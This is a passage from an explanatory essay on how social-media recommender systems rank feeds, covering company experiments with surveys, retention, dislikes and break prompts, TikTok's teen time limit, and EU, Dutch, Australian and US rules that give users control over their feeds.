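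Private requests hide a user's goal from other users but not from Meta. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* noted at the launch that Meta had not said whether requests would contribute to long-term profiles or advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements, under a policy it announced that October (Meta, 2025). If a typed feed request counts as such an interaction, a request that a user makes for her health could also affect the advertisements she sees.

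Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stored requests may reveal sensitive interests. They say such a system needs to collect as little data as possible, restrict who can see it, and let users correct and delete it. A request can stop affecting the feed after seven days and still remain in the company's records, so expiry alone is not enough.

Some people are reluctant to write a goal down for reasons other than privacy. One Bonsai participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to put this in writing when the people living through the conflict could not avoid it. Another felt bad about writing rules for which news to see, though they accepted that an ordinary feed also narrows the news. Others had trouble finding the words, and some wanted to point to example posts instead. Examples would spare them from describing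 the goal, but could reveal it to the platform just as clearly.

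## Company experiments with other ranking objectives and with time limits

A company can change its ranking objective for everyone without waiting for Ana to ask. Large platforms have done this many times, in experiments far bigger than a university could run. They publish few of the results, so much of the public evidence comes from company blog posts, leaked documents and court cases.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected that evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a one-day workshop with 18 specialists from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Where no public source existed, they reported what participants said about their own platforms, without naming the platforms.

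They distinguish four levels at which a company can set a target:

- **The ranking formula** contains predictions about single items, such as the probability of a click.
- **Launch tests**, which usually run for one or two weeks, decide whether a change goes ahead.
- **Team goals** cover 6 to 12 months and compare users who received a team's changes with a holdout group, who did not.
- **Company goals** include revenue and the number of daily users.

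These targets can conflict. Engineers might add an estimate of whether a clip is worth Ana's time to the formula that ranks her clips. If people then used the app less during a two-week test, and the company judged launches by app use, it would not release the new formula to Ana.

### From clicks to surveys

Early recommenders often chose the items that people were most likely to click, which rewarded catchy headlines. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies responded. Yahoo and Facebook began to consider how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Later, Facebook and Flipboard trained software to recognise clickbait from examples that people had labelled.

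Stray and colleagues object that companies fix such problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and that one fix can cause another problem. For example, they say that switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it began to rank by both clicks and watch time. That helps someone who is tired of misleading thumbnails, but it also gives Ana's game clips their advantage in her feed.

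YouTube has since added surveys about what viewers thought of a video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items.

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. When they wrote in 2021, Facebook had published nothing about the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues found some results in leaked documents. The change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the recent changes and a group that had gone without them for six months.

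That is a disappointing result for a measure intended to improve wellbeing, although an average can hide benefits to a minority. If 5 per cent of users gained half a standard deviation each and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, so only very large experiments can detect the effect. Comparing individual users also misses any change in what people post when the ranking rewards different things.

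Facebook later reversed part of its approach for political posts. In 2021, it stopped promoting them on the strength of predicted comments and shares.

### How a few answers become a prediction for everyone

A platform shows each survey to a small sample of users, so it needs some way to estimate what everyone else would have answered. It does this in four steps:

1. A viewer watches a video and answers a question such as "Was this worth your time?"
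2. A model learns how such answers relate to the video, the viewer's history and what she did while watching.
3. The model estimates how any other user would answer about any other video.
4. The ranking formula multiplies that estimate by a weight and adds it to the video's score.

Surveys have an advantage over like and dislike buttons because the platform can choose whom to ask. A small group of very active users supplies most of the clicks on those buttons, whereas a random survey also reaches people who rarely use them.

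The estimates are rough, though. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Several platforms said that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others.

Such a model is likely to fail for users like Ana. Suppose 95 per cent of people with her viewing history still feel as she used to, and 5 per cent have changed their minds as she has. The invented figures below show how many would call each clip worth their time.

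| Clip | Viewers who haven't changed | Viewers who have | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game clip | 70% | 30% | 68% |
| Calm clip | 50% | 90% | 52% |

The model can't separate the two groups, because Ana still watches game clips to the end. Its estimates are correct on average, but they are higher for the game clip. A weight above 40 would have put the calm clip first if the predictions for Ana had been accurate, but with these predictions every increase in the weight puts the game clip further ahead.

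The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants said that people seldom give a video less than four out of five and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has offered mostly flattering options, up to "absolutely outstanding", to separate good videos from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

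Ana would give a more useful answer the next day. Some platforms ask people at the start of a session about the previous one, by which time Ana would know how she had slept. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of the past month and asking how well it matched their goals. These answers wouldn't identify which clip to remove, but a company could use them in its launch tests to reject changes that people regret.

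### Losing views now to keep users later

Retention measures whether people keep using a service, for example by counting daily or monthly users. It can move in the opposite direction from short-term engagement, as it did in several experiments. All rows in the table below except the last come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a target | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
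| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a test group | The group saw about 0.4% more posts after one month | The group was less active after two years |
| A short-video platform learned from skips and similar signals | Fewer of its less active users came back | Their number rose more than 0.15% above the baseline |

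The last result comes from *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), which also found that users reported fewer dislikes.

A team that relied on a two-week test would probably have abandoned YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and kept Facebook's removal of the clickbait term. Each decision would eventually have lost the company users or viewing time.

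### The case for retention, and Ana's case against it

One attraction of retention as an objective is that opening an app takes a decision, unlike staying in a feed that plays the next clip automatically. Optimising for retention also penalises content that people click on and then resent. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), researchers concluded from surveys that people become less loyal to a service when they have to tolerate recommendations they don't want. In later live tests on a commercial video platform, they found that taking account of this tolerance improved retention.

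A better feed also suits companies if it retains more users. Subscription services must keep their subscribers, as Stray and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, and a company that can show that a better feed helps do this does not have to choose between serving users and earning revenue. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other survey models did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether such models correlate with retention.

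Platforms that have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years report that those users spend less time on the service and are less likely to stay. In three-month experiments in 2020, semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Platforms have a commercial reason to keep ranking by engagement but add measures of quality and satisfaction, since the combination can retain more people than engagement alone.

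Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, dispute that retention is a good enough measure of benefit. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* is mainly about chatbots, but it draws a lesson from recommender systems. Companies moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", then mostly defined that value as continued use. The researchers argue that, in practice, such objectives often fail to reduce addiction and can make it worse. They base this argument on earlier research and report no new experiment.

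Allcott and colleagues found in their experiment with payments that some ordinary use comes from habit, which gives the objection some support. A person who returns out of habit raises retention as much as one who returns because last night's videos were worth watching.

Ana's time goal makes the problem easy to see. Here are three ways she could spend a month.

| Ana's month | Days active | Hours watched |
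|---|---|---|
| Two hours every night | 30 | 60 |
| 30 minutes every evening | 30 | 15 |
| 30 minutes on 20 evenings, the other 10 away from the app | 20 | 10 |

A company that maximises watch time would choose the first month. One that counts active days would rate the first and second months equally, so retention conflicts less with Ana's goal than watch time does. But it gives the company no reason to help her get from 60 hours to 15, and it ranks the third month last, so the company records a loss if she takes up an evening pottery class and opens the app less often.

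Every alternative measure has some difficulty. Denton and colleagues accept that what people want in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, and that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures. A company that replaced retention with its own idea of a healthy evening would have to justify it to, for example, a night-shift worker who relaxes with videos at 3 am. The company could avoid some of this problem by asking people how much they want to use the service and measuring how often they keep to that amount.

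### Teaching the system what not to recommend

Dislikes reach a company immediately, while survey results and retention figures arrive slowly. Many recommender systems have nonetheless made poor use of dislikes. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google engineers made better use of them on a short-form content platform with billions of users.

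They worked on candidate generation, the early stage of the system. The model at this stage had learned only from items that people responded to well. Dislikes were handled only in later stages, so the model could keep supplying more of what a user had just rejected.

During training, a model of this kind receives a penalty, called a loss, for each poor prediction. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to recommending an item, the two penalties are:

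loss for an item the user responded to well = −log(*p*)

loss for an item she disliked = −log(1 − *p*)

The first penalty shrinks as *p* rises and the second as *p* falls. At a probability of 0.5, a disliked item adds about 0.69 to the loss. At 0.01, it adds only 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. The engineers could have used the first formula with a negative weight, but that penalty has no lower limit as *p* approaches zero, which can make training unstable.

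The engineers tested the new model on real users and in 2,000 simulations. Each simulated user consumed 49 items at random and spent a long time on the fiftieth. They then compared what the model recommended next when the user also disliked the fiftieth item with what it recommended when she didn't.

| How the model used dislikes | Dislike rate on the home page, real users | Similar recommendations after a dislike, simulation |
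|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Baseline | No reduction |
| As information about the user | −0.34%, not significant | −23% |
| As information and in training | −2.44% | −61% by topic, −64% by creator |

The simulation tested the early stage alone, and only its next set of recommendations. In the live test, later stages were already filtering out some unwanted items, and most users had probably disliked very little. So Ana shouldn't expect 61 per cent fewer game clips. Still, the simulation shows that pressing a button can have no effect on one part of a system, even when the company records the press.

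Among real users, repeated dislikes of the same creator also fell by 9.6 per cent on the home page. In the full-screen feed, viewing that another model classed as unsatisfying fell by 0.35 per cent, while satisfying viewing stayed the same.

The engineers then trained the model on skips, which are far more common than dislikes. The platform's measure of enjoyment rose by 0.40 per cent, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61 per cent. Wang and colleagues count the change as an improvement, and for many users it probably was. But someone trying to stop after 30 minutes will find it harder to leave a feed that has become better at avoiding dull clips.

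Facebook found that negative reactions can help even users who never give them. Users gave these reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. According to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, and a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent. Such predictions rely on similarities between users, so they could be wrong about Ana in the same way as the survey model's.

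### Breaks that keep people coming back

In the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, break reminders help the user, but a platform that maximises time spent would reject them. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* gives such a platform a reason to offer some. It assumes that good recommendations make a person use the service more, that heavy use reduces their interest, and that a break lets it recover. Its equations come from ecology, where they describe predators that multiply until they run short of prey.

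Suppose the system responds to a share *p* of the user's requests with a break instead of an item. Over time, her use settles at:

requests per day = (γ/δ) × *q* × (1 − (α/β) × *q*), where *q* = 1/(1 − *p*)

Here β is how strongly recommendations increase her use, and α is how quickly her use declines without them. γ sets how quickly her interest recovers, and δ sets how quickly use depletes it. Requests are highest when the share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that figure is negative.

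For Ana, let γ/δ be 320 and α/β be 0.25. Without breaks, she would then ask for 240 clips a night, as she used to.

| Share of requests that lead to a break | Requests a night | Clips watched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 |
| 50% | 320 | 160 |
| 69% | 195 | 60 |

The platform would choose the middle row because it has the most requests. Ana would watch a third fewer clips but return to the feed more often. To bring her down to the 60 clips that fit into half an hour, the platform would have to suggest so many breaks that requests would fall below their original level.

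The outcome also depends on what the platform counts as engagement. The formula counts every request, including those that lead to a break. If the platform counted clips watched instead, which may be closer to how it earns advertising revenue, breaks would never increase its total. A user for whom α/β is 0.5 or more would get no breaks under either measure, however much she wanted them.

The researchers tested their method on simulated users whose tastes came from real film ratings. Personalised breaks raised long-term engagement by 5.98 per cent. They did better than a simpler rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold, even though the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, the simpler rule reduced engagement. The researchers say further work must establish how well the model describes real people. Even if it describes them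 well, the method schedules breaks to sustain use, so a person who wants to use the app less needs a different schedule.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, saying it aimed to help them manage their time. Internal documents about the limit accidentally became public in October 2024, when Kentucky sued the company and failed to redact parts of its complaint properly. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported on the documents for NPR, the American public broadcaster, in *States probed TikTok for years*.

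TikTok's own test found that teenagers' use of the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with the prompt, a reduction of 1.4 per cent. One measure of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. An executive described the videos that urge people to take a break as a good talking point with policymakers, but "not altogether effective".

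The complaint also says, according to the Associated Press in *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024), that an executive approved the limit's release only on condition that it had a minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10 per cent, whereas Ana wants to cut hers by 75 per cent. These conditions made the tool less likely to survive if it was effective.

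TikTok's spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The public has seen mostly the state's summaries of those documents, and a judge later sealed the complaint, so outsiders can't easily check the objection. TikTok did not dispute the 1.5-minute figure in its statement.

The app-limit tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16 per cent, a relative reduction more than ten times that from TikTok's prompt. But the participants were adult volunteers who chose their own limits, whereas most of TikTok's teenagers had presumably not asked for one. In some groups, the limits were also much harder to override than TikTok's prompt, which teenagers could easily bypass or turn off.

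Switching a tool on by default gets more people to use it, but doesn't ensure that it works. According to a 2021 Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35 per cent left it on when Meta turned it on for them. TikTok's time limit was also on by default, yet viewing time hardly changed. A prompt that users can dismiss with a tap leaves the decision to them when they are tired and tempted to keep watching.

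The European Commission reached a similar view in preliminary findings in February 2026, calling TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because they are easy to dismiss, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July, the Commission criticised Facebook's and Instagram's tools for the same reason, according to the German broadcaster DW.

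Placebo controls, which have no real effect, can also increase users' satisfaction, according to research cited by Stray and colleagues. A company that judged its time limit by asking whether users felt more in control could therefore get a good result even if the tool saved them no time.

### Changing what companies reward

Better prediction won't help Ana if a company rewards its staff for increasing her use. Moehring and colleagues, an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, point out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. If Ana met her time goal, an advertising-funded app would lose three-quarters of the viewing time it can sell from her use, while a subscription service would collect the same fee unless she cancelled.

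The group's proposals, written mainly for American lawmakers and companies, try to change these incentives as well as the ranking formula:

- Platforms would publish the data and weights behind their rankings, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design recommender systems.
- Users could choose between recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and could say which types of item they want to see or block. Platforms would have to honour those choices.
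- Minors would get a system designed for long-term value by default. A platform that didn't know enough about what benefits them would have to use a non-personalised feed.
- Platforms would continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

For TikTok, publishing team metrics might have been the most useful of these. Parents could have learned in 2023, without a lawsuit, that the company was judging a screen-time limit partly by the limit's press coverage.

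Longer experiments would address the problem that made short tests at YouTube and Facebook misleading. Twelve months may not be long enough, because the public account of Facebook's experiment gives results after one month and after two years, and the reversal could have come at any point in between. Long experiments also deprive the holdout group of changes that may turn out to be improvements.

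The experiments would help users like Ana only if companies measured the right outcome. A year-long test that reported daily users and watch time would measure them more precisely, but those measures would still have the same weaknesses. Auditors would need to know what people wanted at the start and see separate results for those who wanted to use the service less. In its additional guidance for countries outside the United States, the group takes a step in this direction by asking platforms to measure harm to at-risk populations.

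Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content watched by the most exposed 5 per cent of users. A company could treat overuse the same way, looking beyond the average user and judging a new feature by its effect on the people who most often exceed their own limits.

The proposals serve Ana's content goal better than her time goal. The right to choose and block types of item would let her exclude game clips, but it does not extend to time of day or session length. A feed designed for long-term value might stop at 11 pm if its designers counted sleep as part of that value, and the proposals would at least require them to disclose whether they did.

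## What laws and courts require when a user wants a different feed

European Union law already requires some of what Moehring and colleagues propose. If Ana lives in the EU, large platforms must explain how they rank her clips and offer her a feed that isn't based on her viewing history. In the United States, most recent laws on feeds protect children, so as an adult she depends mainly on the settings a company chooses to offer.

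### What Ana can ask for in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, has three rules that bear directly on her feed.

Article 27 covers nearly all online platforms. They must set out in their terms, in plain language, the criteria that matter most in their recommendations and why some count more than others. They must also describe any options for changing those criteria. If there are several, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

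The word "any" means that a platform must describe the options it has, but doesn't have to create new ones. Ana could learn from the terms that the platform ranks her feed mainly by expected watch time and still have no way to change that.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that is not based on profiling. EU privacy law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The alternative does not have to be chronological. A feed of the most popular videos in Ana's country would qualify, and it might contain many game clips.

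Article 25 of the DSA prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. In its guidelines on how the DSA fits with privacy law, it similarly advises platforms to present the feed options equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one (EDPB, 2025).

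### Whether the choice has to last

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in 2025. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) explains that it used summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to a provisional ruling, because Dutch parliamentary elections were approaching. Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that Meta had hidden the feed without profiling behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

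The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Article 27 of the DSA lets users select and change their preferred option but doesn't specify how long a selection lasts. The court therefore relied on Article 25, holding that automatically switching people back was a prohibited "dark pattern" (manipulative interface design), according to Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*. It also found breaches of Articles 27 and 38. AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reports that, in the court's view, the two services gave Dutch users too little power to make "free and autonomous choices" about profiled recommendations.

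The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach for each type of content, including the home page, short videos and comments. It also ordered Meta to keep a user's choice in place when she moved around the app or reopened it. The law firm DLA Piper describes both orders in *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

Meta had two weeks to comply. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that this was impossible and won a limited postponement, which Bits of Freedom reported on 28 October. The election was due at the end of that month, so the delay probably defeated much of the ruling's original purpose.

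A choice that resets is a serious obstacle for someone like Ana. Suppose she opens an app ten times a day and remembers to change the feed nine times out of ten. She would avoid the profiled feed all day on only 35 per cent of days, and she would be most likely to forget when she was tired. With a lasting choice, she has to decide only once, and she can do it when she isn't tired, such as at breakfast.

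The orders protect users in the Netherlands, and courts elsewhere in the EU could read the DSA differently. The orders also concern a choice between feeds that Meta already offered. Typed requests on Threads, which expire within a week, are a harder case because Meta tells users in advance how long a request will last.

### Duties that regulators enforce

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA could change Ana's feed more, but she can't use them to demand a particular setting. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

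In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, European Commission, 2026). It wanted TikTok to disable, over time, features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. A break at night would help Ana with her time goal.

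In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. It objected to autoplay and infinite scroll and could fine Meta up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. These findings are preliminary, so neither company has to redesign anything yet.

The latest stage, on 6 November, concerned what TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says the feed can harm users by endlessly repeating content about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission was particularly concerned about minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead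 to Real Social Media Design Change?*).

TikTok's risk report offers little evidence for that answer. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos that could become harmful through repetition. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support its claim that only a medium risk remains, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also reports how many people adopted its user controls, but not what effect the controls had.

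Ana's game clips are not the kind of content that worried the Commission in November. Its findings would matter much more to her if she had been trying to escape videos about despair.

### A proposed off switch

The Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the Act and the proposed KIDS Act, which concerns children, are the first EU bills to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act. Companies would have to comply 12 months after it entered into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

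Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app on consecutive days. Companies would mostly have to let adults turn these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this still leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable such features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

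An off switch could still help Ana a great deal. In the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, she overruns by about 180 clips a night because her impulsive side has a 0.994 probability of continuing from each clip to the next. If having to tap for each new clip lowered this probability to 0.95, her average overrun would fall to 19 clips, or less than ten minutes. The 0.95 is invented, but the calculation shows that a small change between clips can have a large effect on a long session. Ana could also turn autoplay off in the morning, when she is rested, but it would matter just as much whether she could turn it back on at midnight with one tap.

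Another provision, Article 3, would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law usually protects decisions such as whether to buy something. Under this definition, it would also cover Ana's decision to keep watching at one in the morning, even though she pays nothing.

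It is less clear whether the law would treat her as vulnerable at that hour. Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition that circumstances can make a person vulnerable, as age or disability can. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgement, and ordinary tiredness might not qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion and loneliness are exactly the conditions companies can detect and exploit.

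### Australia's notification

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to give people over 16 what the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called a "genuine and enduring choice" about their feeds. According to AP's summary of the government's statement, *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026), platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. One option would include personalised recommendations, and the other would show posts from friends and creators the user follows. Companies could face penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

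The notification is the main improvement on Article 38, because users wouldn't have to find the option themselves. Its effect would depend largely on what happened when someone dismissed it. Pearlman (2026) writes in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out of algorithm* that most experts would have preferred personalised recommendations to stay off until a user asks for them.

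Ana would get a feed of people she had chosen, which is closer to her content goal than a list of popular videos. She would first have to find her pottery teachers, though, and anyone who followed dozens of gaming channels two years ago would have to unfollow them. The plan would also require services to protect children from addictive features, but that would not help her.

### The United States

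In March 2026, a court in Los Angeles held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She had alleged that the addictive design of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube made her dependent from childhood. According to testimony, she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She told the court that beauty filters and recommended content had worsened her insecurity about her body, and she later developed severe depression. Her lawyers challenged the design of the services rather than particular posts, according to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026) in the newspaper Beijing Business Today.

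Damages compensate one person for past harm, so the award didn't give other users a new setting. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist quoted in the same report, expects that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to reconsider how they design their platforms. Someone like Ana would probably find it much harder to win such a case, because she began watching as an adult, enjoyed it for two years, and would have to prove that the feed caused her bad nights.

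State laws on feeds also focus on minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict feeds personalised with a minor's data unless a parent consents. They also restrict overnight notifications. Minors can therefore have these protections by default, but Ana, as an adult, has no right to request them.

### Which failure each rule reaches

Ana's feed can fail her because its profile of her is outdated, because it never receives the right signal, or because its ranking objective has no term for her goals.

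| Rule | Outdated profile | Missing signal | Missing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 27 | No | Only through settings that already exist | Makes it easier to notice |
| DSA Article 38 | Sets the profile aside | Carries one message: no profiling | No |
| DSA Article 25, as the Dutch court applied it | Keeps it set aside | Stops the app from discarding that message | No |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if a platform has to change its objective |
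| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | No | Yes, for features such as autoplay | No |
| Australia's plan (proposed) | Sets the profile aside | Carries a choice between two feeds | No |
| State laws on minors' feeds | For minors only | No | No |

The EDPB advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled option is on. This is good for Ana's privacy, but it also keeps her new habits out of her profile. After 100 days, each old record would have lost nine-tenths of its weight, but no new records would have replaced it. If she then switched back, her profile would still reflect only her old tastes. She could prevent this by deleting her viewing history, and EU privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances.

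Article 38 also restricts the data a platform uses, not what it tries to maximise. A platform could put the average viewer's watch time into the same formula as before, and if most people watch game clips for longer than calm ones, game clips would still rank first.

Only Articles 34 and 35 could lead to a new objective, and that depends on how the Commission's cases end. The Commission would also have to decide what "adapting" a recommender involves, since a company could show fewer similar videos in a row without giving watch time any less weight.

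### Free expression

Companies can argue that ranking posts is a form of editorial judgement and that governments should not interfere with it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted that a platform engages in expression when it selects posts according to its own content standards. But the majority said it was not considering feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed that shows Ana game clips because she watches them looks more like one of those, though most real feeds combine user behaviour with content standards.

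A right to choose a feed is one of the milder forms of regulation because it doesn't remove posts or exclude speakers. France's parliament went much further in July 2026, voting to ban under-15s from social media. The Constitutional Council stopped the law because of problems with free expression, privacy and age checks, according to Beijing Business Today. Bits of Freedom argues that choice supports free expression, because people can't participate fully in public debate if a company decides what they see.

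The objection is stronger against duties to limit harmful content. Someone has to decide which videos about sadness are harmful, and a cautious company might also hide videos that help people recover. Rules about autoplay, night-time breaks and saving users' choices avoid that problem because they don't depend on what a video is about.

### Lost personalisation

A feed without profiling may be worse. Semi-chronological feeds reduced time spent on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 experiments, and Milli and colleagues found that readers slightly preferred the posts Twitter's algorithm chose. Ana could lose the pottery lessons along with the game clips, because a system with no data about her can't find either.

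That is a good reason not to impose such a feed on everyone, but Article 38 makes it optional for users. Some of the loss may be unnecessary. If Bits of Freedom is right about private messages, Meta made the alternative less convenient in a way unrelated to recommendations.

The more serious problem is that Ana has to choose between a profile built from her behaviour and no profile at all. Dittmer, who draws on Amnesty International's research, wants platforms to build feeds on preferences that users explicitly signal. The trials of typed requests suggest that this is feasible for content. But Article 38 doesn't require it, and a feed that stored Ana's stated interests might count as profiling.

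### Low uptake

Few people change their settings, so a right to opt out may protect hardly anyone. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where confusing choices annoyed users and companies then cited the annoyance as a reason to weaken the law.

Low uptake is weak evidence that people are content, though, when the control is hard to find or keeps resetting. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used a limit-setting tool after the researchers guided them through it. Australia's notification could be a better test than a hidden menu if the platforms word it neutrally.

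Turning features off by default would reach far more people. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in system. That figure excludes people who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want. Viewers who like autoplay would have to turn it back on once, just as Ana would otherwise have to turn it off once.

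According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok raised a different objection during the consultation, arguing that the science of digital addiction is still developing and that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. The small effects on mood in the deactivation experiments give that argument some support, but it applies mainly to limits a government would impose on everyone. When Ana sets her own limit of 30 minutes, the platform can respect it without knowing whether the thirty-first minute would harm her.
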